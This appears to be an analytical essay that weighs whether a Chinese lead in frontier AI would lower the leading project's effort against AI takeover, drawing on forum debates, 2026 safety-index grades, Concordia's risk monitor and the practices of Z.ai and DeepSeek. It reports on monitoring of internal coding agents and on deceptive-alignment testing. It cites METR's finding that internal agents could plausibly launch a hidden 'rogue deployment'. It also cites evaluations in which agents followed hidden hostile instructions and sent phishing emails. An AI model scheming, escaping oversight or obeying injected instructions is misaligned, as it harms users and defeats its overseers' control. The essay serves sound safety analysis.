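# Would a Chinese lead in frontier AI reduce the leading project's effort to prevent AI takeover?

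## The claim and what it compares

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI model on examples and rewards instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and then test whether it behaves as they hoped. The model can therefore end up with aims that they neither chose nor detected in testing. In a chatbot this is mostly a nuisance, but AI safety researchers worry about later systems that plan better than the people who supervise them and that already work inside companies, laboratories and armies. The most extreme outcome they worry about is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human institutions against the will of the people responsible for them.

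"Takeover" can also mean that a person or party uses AI to seize power, and discussions of China easily confuse the two meanings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, treats misuse and misalignment as separate problems. Against misuse, it proposes security, access restrictions and monitoring to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. These measures do little if the model itself has the wrong goals. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares the two outcomes and finds it plausible that human takeover would be worse. If a Chinese leadership ruled the world through obedient AI, that would not be an AI takeover, because the AI would be doing what its makers wanted.

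A project that wants to prevent takeover has to commit staff, money and compute (the processing capacity of its chips) and accept delay. Together these are its safety effort. The term excludes content moderation and censorship, although companies in both countries label much of that work "safety". No one knows how much effort would be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the safety testing that recent bills would require at about a thousandth of the cost of training a top model, or one per cent after an allowance for complexity, personnel and delay. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a larger figure in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong ("x risk" is existential risk), where he clarifies a view that another participant had attributed to him. He thinks a developer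 that spent 5 per cent more than short-sighted commercial interest would justify would have a reasonable chance of avoiding takeover, by which he means that the chance of takeover might still be 50 per cent.

Which country leads affects the risk of AI takeover only if a project's efforts to prevent takeover can change that risk. A participant in the same thread lays out the argument in three steps: present methods can produce a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that stays under control, doing so takes nontrivial time and resources, and American companies are much more likely than Chinese ones to commit them. The participant finds the last step reasonable but gives the first a low probability. Anyone who shares that pessimism has little reason to care which country builds superintelligence first, as far as takeover is concerned.

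### The claim and its three arguments

One of the plainest statements of the claim comes from OscarD (2025), who writes in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* that by default he expects a Chinese lead to mean "less effort from the leading AI project in preventing AI takeover". CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, and the leading project is the company or state programme with the most capable AI systems at a given time. The essay appeared on 22 October 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Most of it concerns welfare, freedom and moral progress under Chinese dominance, and three paragraphs discuss takeover. In the comments, OscarD added that he has no particular expertise on China, though he works in international AI governance, and that each of his considerations is fairly fuzzy.

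OscarD begins by noting that most work on misaligned AI has come from the West, and his impression is that far fewer people in China deeply grasp the risk. A project whose staff and regulators do not believe in a danger will presumably put little effort into preventing it. This is the developer effect, the part of any difference in safety effort that comes from who leads, through their beliefs, staff, rules and institutions. He weakens the argument by adding that part of the shortfall reflects the West's general lead in AI research rather than a deep cultural difference. He seems not to notice how much this concedes. If Chinese researchers think less about takeover because they work on less advanced systems, taking the lead would remove some of the cause.

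In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 LessWrong thread about artificial general intelligence under the Chinese Communist Party or the US government, a commenter asked where China's counterparts were to the British and American AI safety institutes, or to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The commenter also asked whether any Chinese company had published safety plans as detailed as those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and whether Chinese staff had resigned in protest over safety. The commenter suspected that what China calls AI safety research deals mostly with factual errors and politically awkward answers. Someone replied with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as evidence that people in China do discuss AI safety and sometimes consider human extinction.

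People divide along similar lines over free speech in China. One writer in the x-risk thread is "not betting on Chinese Yudkowsky", meaning a Chinese equivalent of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone. The same writer doesn't expect whistleblowers from Chinese laboratories either. By contrast, in *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, someone who has run classes at a Chinese university describes a short list of censored topics (the party itself, Xi Jinping, Uyghurs, Tibet, Taiwan) and would bet that people there can discuss AI risk freely. Both could be right, because a professor may be free to lecture on extinction even if an engineer who leaks a failed safety test would go to prison.

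OscarD next argues that because the United States is ahead now, China's lead would probably be narrow if it did overtake, and both countries would race recklessly to avoid falling behind. An American leader has a better chance of a large lead and could use some of it for safety at the crucial moment, though OscarD leaves open whether it would. A footnote adds that a three-month pause looks more feasible to a country that is one year ahead than to one that is one month ahead. This is the gap effect, the part of the difference that comes from the size of the lead, whoever holds it.

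OscarD also considers a way that a Chinese lead could help safety. If China leads, Beijing has probably put its AI developers under central state control, and with fewer projects racing each other inside the country, there might be more room for safety work. He thinks this offset is relatively weak and says that centralisation creates other problems, which he doesn't name. On balance, he expects a Chinese lead to significantly reduce the chances of solving alignment in time. "Structure effect" is the general term for the part of the difference that comes from how many projects compete inside the leading country and who controls them.

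### Why the effects need separate accounts

A toy calculation shows how easily a gap effect can pass for a developer effect. Take delay alone and suppose that any leader, in either country, would spend a quarter of its lead on safety. An American project twelve months ahead stops for three months. A Chinese project one month ahead stops for about a week. An observer would see the Chinese project make a twelfth of the American effort and might put it down to Chinese indifference, although by construction the two care equally. Swap the leads and the Americans look indifferent. A developer effect would show up as a different fraction at the same lead. (Real leaders need not keep to a constant fraction, of course. With three weeks in hand they may spend nothing at all.)

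Some of the planning literature treats the lead this way, as time available for safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks strategies by the political will they need and the time they leave for that work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, a lead secured by the US government one to three years, and a company's own lead two to nine months. In the lowest case, a small team works with limited compute inside an institution that barely cares. A leader can therefore have time for safety work but lack the will to do it. *AI2040*, another planning exercise, includes a case with a lead of one to twelve months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes by default that the leader leans towards proceeding and accepts a large chance of takeover to improve its odds of winning. Nobody has measured this tendency, but the assumption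 does not depend on the leader being Chinese.

A narrow American lead would therefore have the same gap effect as a narrow Chinese one. The gap effect is a reason to fear close races, and it is a reason to fear a Chinese lead only if we also expect that lead to be narrower than an American one. The developer effect and the structure effect concern China specifically.

The forecast is also weak because the leading project's closest rival may be in the same country. A lead is the number of months the second project needs to reach the leader's present capability. The United States could be a year ahead of China while its best company is six weeks ahead of a rival in the same city. That company could pause for only six weeks before its rival caught up, unless the rivals agreed to stop together or the US government made them. OscarD says Chinese centralisation might reduce domestic racing, but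 he does not account for how domestic racing limits the time an American leader would have.

A large lead does not automatically produce safety effort, either. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that better export controls and action against rivals who copy American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do with the year or two they hope to gain, and what good it is to get there first if they then do nothing while the others catch up.

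### The comparison and the evidence for it

If a Chinese and an American project each had the same lead, say six months, any difference in their effort to prevent AI takeover must come from the developer or from the structure. If each had the lead it would probably have, the difference would also include the gap effect, which comes from the size of the lead. OscarD's claim is about this total difference. It could hold with the probable leads even if it failed with equal ones, so a reader can accept it without accepting that a Chinese project would make less effort than an American one with the same lead.

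The difference matters for policy because, according to a commenter in the thread on Chinese and American AGI, people very rarely face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China. More often they choose between an America whose Chinese rivals are 6 to 12 months behind and an America whose rivals are 3 to 6 months behind. The leader is American in both cases, so the developer effect doesn't apply. OscarD takes his conclusion to support denying China AI chips. Where chip controls only widen an existing American lead, his argument on takeover has to rest on the gap effect, and Chinese researchers' beliefs about misalignment hardly matter to it.

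American companies lead in frontier AI, so nobody has observed how much effort a leading Chinese project would put into safety, and the evidence has to be indirect. The strongest evidence is behaviour that requires a sacrifice. For example, a company might hold back a release, move compute from products to safety research, or act on a dangerous capability it finds in testing, and a government might make companies wait. Promises are weaker evidence because they require little sacrifice until they become binding.

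Even when a trailing company makes sacrifices for safety, its behaviour may not show what it would do in the lead. Chinese companies have weaker models than the leaders, so they have less reason to fear their own models. They also have fewer chips to spare for safety work. If they hold back, they give up less, because they are not yet close to winning the race. Taking the lead would change these conditions, and some of the changes would raise a project's safety effort while others would lower it. No one knows which effect would be larger. The evidence on leading American projects is direct, but it covers only one side of the comparison. Government records, published scenarios, race models and experiments add only limited, indirect evidence.

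### Takeover, or whose values prevail

Many people who want America to win are concerned about something other than takeover. One participant in the x-risk thread reports that, in their experience, the main concern is a much less valuable far future under Chinese control. A commenter from Hong Kong, in *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to develop AGI before China does?*, goes further and holds that the winner's identity matters in situations where technical alignment succeeds, at least to some extent. That is sound only if the winner's identity doesn't affect whether alignment succeeds, which OscarD disputes. Another participant in the x-risk thread has heard the same people name takeover as their central worry in one setting and Chinese values in another, and suspects they pick whichever reason will persuade the listener.

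One participant in the same thread makes the only attempt to put numbers on the mix, calling the badness of a Chinese win "somewhat evenly split", with maybe two fifths coming from added risk of misaligned AI takeover and three fifths from a worse future if no takeover happens. This is a rough guess, and the participant adds that a Chinese win goes together with a close race, which probably means more racing and more takeover risk whoever wins. Some of the two fifths therefore comes from the gap effect, so the share left for the developer and structure effects could be a good deal smaller. The split also does not give the size of the total. Another participant favours American advantage mainly because a larger lead lets the United States use more of it for safety without needing international cooperation. That argument relies only on the gap effect, and the participant would not be surprised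 to rank things differently in six months.

People who doubt the claim focus on what governments would do. The person who opened the x-risk thread assumes that a state will eventually have to shut down or seize profitable and popular AI projects, and is not confident that the United States would do it. In a comment on OscarD's essay, Joseph_Chu relayed an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a member of the Chinese Politburo as very serious about AI takeover and said he thought China was more likely than America to act. OscarD had not seen the interview and stood by his view that AI safety is more prominent in the West. Hinton's account is weak evidence because it is a second-hand report of one conversation.

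The fullest case against the claim is *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a LessWrong essay of June 2026. It argues that Beijing already slows AI for the sake of other national priorities, and that a party preoccupied with holding power has its own motive to stop a rogue system. The essay concedes that the charge that Chinese companies put less time and care into safety than the American AI community "does seem true", but finds no compelling evidence that Chinese models are less safe in practice as a result. It therefore roughly agrees with OscarD about Chinese developers today, but disagrees about whether the state would make up the shortfall if one of them were in the lead.

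## Safety grades of nine AI companies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades the leading AI companies on safety twice a year. Its latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers five American companies, three Chinese ones and the French company Mistral. The index is the obvious place to check OscarD's impression that Chinese developers take AI takeover less seriously.

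The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which they grouped into six domains: testing for dangerous capabilities, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Seven outside reviewers gave each company a letter grade for every domain within their expertise. The institute converted the letters to points (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F) and averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so existential safety makes up one sixth of it.

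| Company | Country | Overall score | Existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | D+ | 46 | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | D+ | 28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | D | 40 | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | F | 9 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | 0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | 4 | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | 0 | No |
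| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | 0 | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | 0 | No |

(Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but counts as American here because Google owns it.)

No company scored above a C+ overall. The ranking does not fully follow nationality, since two Chinese companies ranked above xAI. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies, on 2 December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Since then, Meta's grade has risen, while those of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have fallen.

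### What the existential-safety grade measures

Of the six domains, existential safety is the most relevant to preventing AI takeover. It covers how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human ability. Reviewers consider four indicators. They check whether the company has published a strategy for keeping such systems aligned and under control, and whether it has monitoring that would catch a misaligned model during internal use. They also consider its technical safety research and its support for outside safety researchers.

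The grades only loosely measure a company's effort to prevent AI takeover. The Future of Life Institute's definition of a good strategy also requires a company to explain how it would stop insiders from seizing power with a superintelligence and how society would cope with mass unemployment. A company could lose marks for ignoring unemployment even if its work on misalignment were excellent, though this doesn't seem to be true of any of the nine.

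According to the reviewers, even the three leaders lack an explicit safety strategy. These companies scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". No company has published a numerical bound on the chance that control or alignment fails. The three Chinese companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral all got an F. The reviewers found little engagement with the subject or little credible strategy at each of these companies except Meta. The grades put Chinese developers behind the American leaders on preventing takeover, though the leaders' plans are weak and the Chinese companies have no plan visible to outsiders.

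Some of the evidence behind the D+ grades shows real effort. OpenAI uses a frontier-class model to monitor its internal coding agents. The model reads the agents' full interactions, including their reasoning, and raises an alert when an agent seems to act against the user's intent. This monitoring needs compute, which OpenAI pays for before any customer is involved. Anthropic has promised to collect logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse them. The institute found no such public plan at xAI, Mistral or any of the three Chinese companies, although Z.ai claimed in its survey answers to have internal monitoring.

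### The American average without Anthropic and OpenAI

Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and came back with an objection to national comparisons. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he concedes that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. But he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic carry the American average, and that without them "a lot of the safety differential that gets reported would disappear". The rest of the American field would keep a slim edge. The episode's written notes go further and have most of the difference evaporating. (Labenz paid for his own trip. Anthropic sponsored the episode.)

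In the Index, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the American average drops to 1.33 and the gap to 0.59, a reduction of about 44 per cent. That fits what Labenz said aloud but not the stronger wording in the notes. Google DeepMind accounts for most of the remaining gap. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese companies, which is less than the difference between a D and a D+.

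The result varies a lot by domain. The next table converts the published letter grades into points and averages them by country. These averages are rough because the letter grades are rounded down. Z.ai's six grades, for example, average 0.57 points, while its published score is 0.88, so a domain graded F can still have earned a few tenths of a point.

| Domain | Five US companies | US without Anthropic and OpenAI | Three Chinese companies |
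|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Governance | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The two countries' grades for current harms are almost equal, and without Anthropic and OpenAI the American grade is lower than the Chinese one. Of all the domains, this one depends most on how models behave, as measured by public safety benchmarks, and least on what companies publish. The result therefore gives some support to the June 2026 essay that found no compelling evidence that Chinese models are less safe in practice. The support is limited because the domain has little to do with takeover. It also covers lawsuits over deaths, sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok made of real people, and military contracts, and these lower several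 American grades.

Excluding Anthropic and OpenAI removes more than half of the gap between American and Chinese companies on existential safety. The rest comes from Google DeepMind's D, since Meta and xAI have the same F as the Chinese companies. If Chinese nationality alone explained low effort on takeover, we would expect these weaker American companies to score higher.

But Labenz's subtraction tests whether American companies in general are safer than Chinese ones, while OscarD's claim is about the leading project. Labenz himself calls OpenAI and Anthropic the duopoly that leads in both capability and safety. If an American project leads, it will probably belong to one of those two, so an average that leaves them out describes companies that would not be making the decisions. OpenAI scores 1.40 points higher than Z.ai, the best-graded Chinese company, and Anthropic scores 1.78 points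 higher. Both margins are wider than the gap between the national averages.

It also matters which American company leads. Anthropic scores 2.01 points higher than xAI, nearly twice the gap between the countries, and if xAI took the lead, two Chinese companies would have better grades than the American leader. There is even less evidence about the Chinese companies. Labenz, using a generous definition, counts ten to twelve developers at or near the frontier in each country. Most of the Chinese ones have no grade in the Index, and the eventual leader could be one of them.

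The most capable companies also have the best grades, perhaps partly because people who already worried about AI founded Anthropic and then happened to build strong models. Anthropic told the institute that it began as a safety research lab. But being ahead may itself raise a company's safety effort, so a Chinese company that took the lead might earn a better grade. The American companies Meta and xAI scored close to the Chinese companies, which is some evidence for this. However, that comparison covers only five companies, and Meta's score is twice xAI's.

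### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, tests the models themselves. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises its monitoring platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025. The report covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four domains: cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control, the broader term used in China and internationally for AI acting outside human control. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026. According to the notes to Cognitive Revolution, it now plots 47 models and includes manipulation as a fifth domain.

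Each model receives a capability score and a safety score. The chart has a diagonal line along which safety rises one for one with capability, an idea from Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Models below the line have safeguards that lag behind their abilities. Labenz reports that in the major risk categories, proprietary models, which are mostly American, sit on the line or a little above it, while models with open weights (published parameters that anyone can run or modify), which are mostly Chinese, tend to fall below it. He finds the same order in work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to break, followed by Gemini and Grok, then Chinese models.

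This evidence doesn't depend on company paperwork, and it is hard to dismiss as Western bias because a Chinese organisation publishes it about Chinese models. It conflicts with the near-tie on current harms, perhaps because Concordia focuses on severe risks.

One problem with the chart is that it divides models by how developers release them, which is close to dividing them by country but not the same. Labenz points out that Chinese apps often have a separate monitor that cuts off forbidden answers halfway through, which tests of the model alone don't cover. A Chinese company in the lead might also stop publishing its weights. Three of the five domains (cyber, biological and chemical) mainly concern what people might do with a model, and a company can make its model refuse to help with a virus without knowing whether the model is misaligned.

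Published trends show loss-of-control risk growing among the riskiest models, but they don't compare American and Chinese efforts to prevent it either. In Concordia's first report, the highest loss-of-control risk index had risen 50 per cent in a year. In August 2026, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The scores are also composites, and Labenz admits that he has not traced them back to what the models actually do.

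For OscarD's claim, a model's position relative to the line matters more than its absolute risk. A weak model with poor safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong model with good ones, but its developer has still done less about the danger it created. By that standard, Concordia's results modestly support the claim, at least for current developers.

### How far the grades reward disclosure

Most of the Index is based on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves. It surveyed the companies to fill the gaps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. So Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did.

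Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Others include reporting to a G7 process, signing the European Union's code of practice and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A Chinese company could neglect all of these and still test its models carefully. However, not answering the survey does not seem to have lowered scores much, since Alibaba did not respond and finished a hundredth of a point behind Z.ai, which did.

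None of the three Chinese companies in the Index has published a safety framework, although all three have signed a set of general commitments. Labenz's best guess is that companies and the government in China both regard standard-setting as the government's job, so a company that published its own rules would be overstepping. If he is right, the lack of a published framework is weak evidence that a company isn't doing the safety work.

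I would give this defence more weight if the state had rules on AI takeover for companies to follow. In its own summary of Chinese law, the institute found no binding national regulation or standard that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. Its reviewers also seem to have been lenient in letting China's general regulatory environment raise the companies' grades. They still called it "complete passivity" for a developer of highly advanced AI to leave existential safety to government guidance.

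American frameworks are weaker than their length suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing open research directions instead of safeguards. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The American lead of about one and a half points for frameworks therefore partly reflects more documentation. The Index's reviewers also marked down the leading American companies for weakening their promises to pause.

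Inspection from inside a company is better evidence than disclosure, but so far it covers only one country. In a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. These four companies have the four highest grades in the Index. Giving METR access counts in their favour, but its findings show that a high grade relative to other companies does not rule out this risk.

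The panel is mostly Western. Only one of the seven reviewers works in China: Yi Zeng, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The others include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, both well known for their concern about extreme risks. A strict panel would lower every company's grades but would not necessarily widen the gap between countries. The institute that runs the grading keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether Zeng graded the Chinese companies differently from the other reviewers. It also sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. With so few reviewers and so much discretion, a difference of a tenth of a point should be disregarded.

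### Staff, compute and money

None of the 37 indicators measures safety effort, whether in staff, money, compute or delay. The survey includes a question about how many technical staff work mainly on AI safety research, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks and filtering harmful requests, so they may spend little time on preventing takeover. OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three said how many people work on them.

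The evidence on safety spending mostly concerns grants to outside researchers. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute created. Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at any of the Chinese companies, nor at Meta, xAI or Mistral. The leading companies probably spend much more internally on preventing takeover, but they do not publish the amount, so outsiders cannot tell whether it comes near the extra 5 per cent that Greenblatt has in mind.

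Research output is the closest available substitute. The institute extended an existing list of company publications relevant to extreme risks, which leaves out capability research and papers on factual errors. The extended list has 123 papers from the five American companies between 2023 and May 2026, and four from the three Chinese ones, all four from Alibaba. Labenz's subtraction of Anthropic and OpenAI makes less difference here. The other three American companies still have 49 papers, 40 of them from Google DeepMind, and the gap between the American and Chinese averages shrinks by only about a third.

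Paper counts are an imperfect measure of a company's safety effort. A company may care about safety but have no researchers to spare for publishing, while one with a large research staff may publish a great deal without changing how it builds its models. Still, thirty to one is a big difference, and papers of this kind take researchers' time and compute. The count omits the universities and state laboratories where, according to Labenz, much of China's safety research takes place, though their work would matter to a leading Chinese company only if the company used it.

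## Z.ai and DeepSeek: tests, promises and releases

If a Chinese company took the lead in AI, it could plausibly be Z.ai or DeepSeek. Both became known for releasing strong models for free, and both scored poorly in the Index, but they have handled safety quite differently.

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019 under the name Zhipu, which many news reports still use. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. It released GLM-5 in February of that year, GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 in November. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.4 immediately. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it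 answers, and released V4 in 2026.

### The Seoul pledge

Zhipu and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below them. They were to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

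Z.ai did not publish a framework by then. In the Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 index, the company chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The framework was almost sixteen months late by the institute's cut-off date in June 2026. Press coverage of the two GLM launches since that date describes safeguards and delays but no framework.

Seven of the nine companies in the Index signed the Seoul commitments. The five American signatories have published frameworks, but Z.ai and France's Mistral have not. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, though all three Chinese companies accepted a separate set of general commitments. Labenz, in Cognitive Revolution, calls the missing Chinese frameworks a real failure. That failure is harder to attribute to nationality because Mistral also signed and did not publish a framework, but the broken promises are still evidence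 about Z.ai and Mistral themselves.

Z.ai also told the institute that it has a written policy of promptly informing the regulator if testing shows that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said that it has no such policy. Z.ai's assurance is weaker without the missing framework, because nobody outside the company knows where the threshold lies or what tests would show that a model had crossed it.

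### What Z.ai says it does

Z.ai publishes very little about dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found no details of tests for biological or chemical risk in Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5, and nothing on manipulation, scheming (a model hiding its real aims from its developers) or the model's ability to automate AI research. The report included a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding weaknesses in real software, but Z.ai presented it as an achievement and drew no conclusion about risk. No outside organisation tested the company's top model for dangerous capabilities before release.

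Z.ai comes across as more careful in its survey answers. It said that before release it had fine-tuned its current model (trained it further) to see how dangerous the model could become in one area, "deceptive alignment / autonomy". A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training while keeping other goals, so this tests for something close to takeover. OpenAI did no fine-tuning of this kind for GPT-5.5, though it tested a version of that model without the usual refusals.

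Z.ai also claimed to have formal rules for using new models internally, covering risks such as scheming and AI research, though these rules are looser than those for public release. It said it keeps logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, checks them for unexpected attempts by the AI to act in the real world, and can edit or regenerate suspicious outputs as they appear. It reported that in an emergency it can return every user to an earlier model within twelve hours, and that it had tested this in the past year. It also reported a live drill, a named incident commander and a 24-hour line to government agencies.

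If all of this is true, Z.ai takes loss of control more seriously than its F for existential safety suggests. One reason for doubt is that the survey was mostly multiple choice, and Z.ai ticked every emergency measure listed. OpenAI backed many of its answers with public descriptions that others can criticise, whereas Z.ai has published neither the method nor the result of its deception test. It is also unclear who ran that test, because the only safety team Z.ai lists works on immediate product safety.

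Z.ai's leaders have said more about extreme risk than most. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. According to the institute, no corporate leader from any other company in the Index signed it. Zhang and the chief scientist, Tang Jie, have acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks. But signing doesn't require Z.ai to give anything up until a ban exists, and the company continues to build larger models. Z.ai says it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control. It says it has not published the plan because the field is moving fast and the solutions are still uncertain.

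### Why Z.ai began to hold back its weights

Z.ai has now held back a product twice, which is better evidence than a survey answer. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it withheld the weights for two weeks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

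Z.ai had a specific reason for concern because its new model, GLM-5.3, was good at finding software flaws, and that ability can help criminals exploit flaws as well as help defenders repair them. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the model's CyberGym score as 84.5 per cent, about double that of GLM-5 six months earlier and slightly above the 83.8 per cent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In trials with Chinese universities and security firms, the model found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

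Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* adds that Z.ai kept its two-week promise but replaced a permissive licence with one that requires a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion. It gave no date for releasing GLM-5.4's weights, and said only that they would follow once it had finished hardening the model. Some Chinese researchers want to make such hardening standard for all open models.

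Xataka suspects that Z.ai's motive is commercial and that safety is the official argument. Z.ai had already started to raise its prices, and a customer who cannot download a model has to pay for a subscription. A two-week delay costs the company little while it sells access, and may even earn it money. Xataka also reports that Z.ai will withhold GLM-5.4's API, the interface through which other companies build a model into their own products, until it completes a safety evaluation. That would mean giving up revenue, which counts against a commercial motive. But Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) connects only the weights with safety work and says the API will come later.

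Whatever the motive, these delays mostly address misuse. Z.ai let its own subscribers use GLM-5.4 from the first day, before it had finished its safety work. That order makes sense if the worry is that strangers will strip out the safeguards, but less sense if the model itself might have the wrong goals, because such a model is also dangerous on its developer's servers.

Even so, open weights matter for takeover because a company that finds a hidden goal in its model cannot recall or monitor the copies other people have downloaded. It can only withdraw the model from its own service. Labenz found Chinese officials and researchers fairly relaxed about this, partly because they believe the state could remove a model from the Chinese internet by pressuring cloud providers. According to Cognitive Revolution, no other government can do that, so the model would remain available outside China even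 if China removed it at home.

Publishing weights also gives away the lead, because rivals can download the leader's best model, which leaves the leader no extra time to work on safety. A Chinese company that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have a strong reason to stop publishing weights, whatever it thought about risk. Z.ai may already be moving in that direction with GLM-5.4.

### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

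DeepSeek's original paper on R1, in January 2025, contained almost nothing on safety. DeepSeek mentioned safety training mainly to explain why R1 refused some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge and so scored worse. The version that *Nature* published that September, after peer review, came with a long safety section. DeepSeek compared R1 with other companies' models on public benchmarks, tried jailbreaks on it and tested it in many languages. It rated R1's inherent safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that the filters on its own service raised it considerably. Anyone who downloads the weights runs the model without those filters.

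The tests in *Nature* covered harmful, illegal and discriminatory answers, but not whether R1 would deceive its developers or resist their control. Still, the paper shows that DeepSeek can carry out a serious safety evaluation and will publish one when a journal reviews its work. V4's documentation had no such review. The Future of Life Institute searched it for tests of biological and chemical risk, cyberattack, automated AI research, scheming and manipulation, and found none.

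The best-known outside evaluation of DeepSeek comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 models with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025. Evaluators sent the models openly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak. An updated version of R1, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Evaluators also hid hostile instructions in material that AI agents had to read while working for a user. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average twelve times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware.

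CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason. They show that DeepSeek had put far less work into making its models resist misuse. In both tests R1 was carrying out someone else's instructions, so the results don't show that it was misaligned. But a company that leaves out easy, familiar safeguards seems unlikely to have done much work on the harder problem of preventing misalignment.

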